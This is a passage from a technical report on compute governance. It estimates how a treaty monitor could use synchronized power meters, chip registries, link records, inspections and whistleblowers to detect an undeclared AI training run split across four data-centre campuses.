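*Verifying International Agreements on AI* distinguishes between checking that declared work is what the operator claims and checking that there is no undeclared work. An undeclared run split across several sites would leave a small gap in each site's accounts, so the monitor needs records it can compare across all the sites to find it.

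| Request | What it adds | Does it rest on trusting the operator? |
|---|---|---|
| Power readings from every site, on one clock | Changes in load, cadence and pauses that several sites share | No, if the monitor owns and seals the meters |
| A list of AI chips by site and building, with installation dates | The most computing each site could contribute, and the load that new equipment should add | Yes, until inspectors count chips or compare the list with sales records |
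| Records of links between sites, including endpoints, times and bytes | Which groups of chips are working together | Mostly; taps or a carrier's records can check the volume |
| A declaration of each large run, with its dates, chips, step time and exchange interval | A prediction to compare with the other records | Yes, until the monitor tests it |

The monitor needs at least two readings a second to follow the cadence, and each reading needs an accurate time. With a cadence of one second, a clock error of half a second would line up one site's peaks with another's dips. A clock that gained a second a day would be half a second off after 12 hours, so the meters should take their time from a shared source such as satellite signals.

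An operator's declaration could be false, but the monitor can check it against power and network records, and a false one can be hard to keep consistent with them. If an operator declares a run on two campuses with a step every five seconds, the electricity meters at both should record that rhythm on the declared dates, and the link between the campuses should carry data at the declared interval. The monitor could also rerun a sample of the declared work on secure chips, though the methods for this still have unsolved problems.

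Adding up the accounts won't be enough. If a campus's power use is no easier to account for than that of the single chips Kimpson and colleagues tested, a run that uses 5% of the campus's power could fall within the error. The monitor therefore has to match particular jobs to particular chips as well as compare totals.

### Checks that don't use electricity

People may be the quickest source of evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes whistleblower programs and staff interviews as relatively simple, with precedents in other fields. It is unclear how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal or convincing they are. Splitting a run might help the monitor, because someone has to reserve chips at each site and arrange capacity on the links, and inspectors could interview those people separately and compare their accounts.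 But technicians at any one site may not know which run their chips belong to.

Security features inside the chips could eventually provide much better evidence by logging the chips' activity for confidential analysis. These features still have unsolved technical problems, and operators might have to replace chips that aren't secure enough. In the meantime, a monitor could use ordinary inspections to check the list of chips and the network connections. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, found that chip registries, whistleblowers and inspections work better against distributed training than monitoring traffic from outside does.

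### A worked case: 10^27 FLOP on four campuses

Suppose a provider uses recent chips to train a trillion-parameter model with 10^27 FLOP over 100 days. The run draws 200 MW, split equally among four campuses that each draw another 1 GW for other work. Each training step takes five seconds.

The run could raise the load at each campus by as much as 50 MW. That is within the daily swing, but it would show up in averages over weeks. If the run displaced inference, the rise would be only about 15 MW. A big new customer could cause a rise of either size.

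If the run's power dips by 30% during each exchange, the load at each campus would swing by about 15 MW, or 1.4%, each time. The monitor would have to search for slower cycles than Kimpson and colleagues' detector does, and smoothing or other customers' training could mask the swing.

Traffic between the campuses depends most on the training method. If the four campuses exchange data around a ring, each link carries three quarters of the exchanged data in each direction. That comes to 26 PB a day for synchronous training and 65 TB a day for low-communication training with a 4-bit exchange every 500 seconds. Only the synchronous traffic would stand out on most routes, and a monitor could not tell from either volume how many FLOP the run used.

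#### With one meter

A monitor with a meter at only one campus could conclude very little. It would probably find training there, but it would at most other large cloud sites too. A lasting 50 MW rise would be a good reason to question the operator but wouldn't prove anything, and a 15 MW rise probably wouldn't stand out.

If the monitor managed to isolate the job at one campus, it would measure only a quarter of the run. A 50 MW job over 100 days comes to 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is still above California's threshold. The monitor could therefore establish that a run this large exceeded the threshold without finding the other three campuses, but it would underestimate the model's training compute by a factor of four.

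#### With all the meters

Adding the four meters together would make a 50 MW rise at each campus stand out clearly. But if the run displaced inference and each campus's load typically varied by 20 MW, the combined rise would be only 1.2 to 1.5 times the typical variation in the total, so the load level still wouldn't reveal the run.

Shared pauses after hardware faults, like those in Google's Gemini 2.5 run, could be much better evidence. If the chips in this run fell to idle power during a pause, as the servers in Chaudhary and colleagues' model would, each campus's load would drop by about 40 MW for tens of seconds, nearly three times the swing from the cadence.

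Suppose two unrelated jobs each pause three times an hour, and the monitor counts two pauses as a match if they start within five seconds of each other. Each pause then has about a 0.8% chance of matching by chance. Over a day, unrelated jobs would share fewer than one of their 72 pauses on average, while parts of one synchronous run should share nearly all of them. The monitor would first have to rule out grid disturbances as the cause of the shared pauses.

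With readings from all the meters, the monitor could probably link the parts of a synchronous run, even one that had taken over chips from other training. This judgement is based on how such runs work, and researchers haven't tested whether a monitor can pick out 40 MW pauses at a busy gigawatt campus. An operator could also hide the pauses by using batteries or extra work to keep its power draw steady.

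The run's size would be less certain. If power draw rose by the full 200 MW, the monitor could estimate the total at 4 × 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, depending on the chips and the number format. If it had only the cadence, it would have to allow for a job as small as 16 MW at each campus. Even that would total about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP on older chips.

With low-communication training, a monitor could at best identify four separate training jobs from the meter readings. The campuses might never pause together, so the monitor could have no good reason to count the four jobs as one run.

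#### With link records too

Accurate link records would connect the four jobs by showing the same groups of chips exchanging data for 100 days, either directly or through a central program. The monitor could then apply the European Commission's formula to all the chips involved. About 74,000 chips, each with a maximum speed of 5.4 × 10^15 operations a second, would complete 10^27 FLOP in 100 days at 30% utilisation. At 20% to 40% utilisation, the total would be between 0.7 × 10^27 and 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, well above every threshold in the table.

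If the operator falsified the records, the monitor could still count the bytes on each link with its own taps. A synchronous run would send 26 PB a day, which would contradict a claim that the campuses were working separately. A low-communication run would send 65 TB a day, encrypted and mixed with the campuses' other traffic, so the taps would probably not expose the lie. The monitor would then have to rely on inspectors finding inconsistencies in the work declared for the chips, or on someone inside the company reporting the run.
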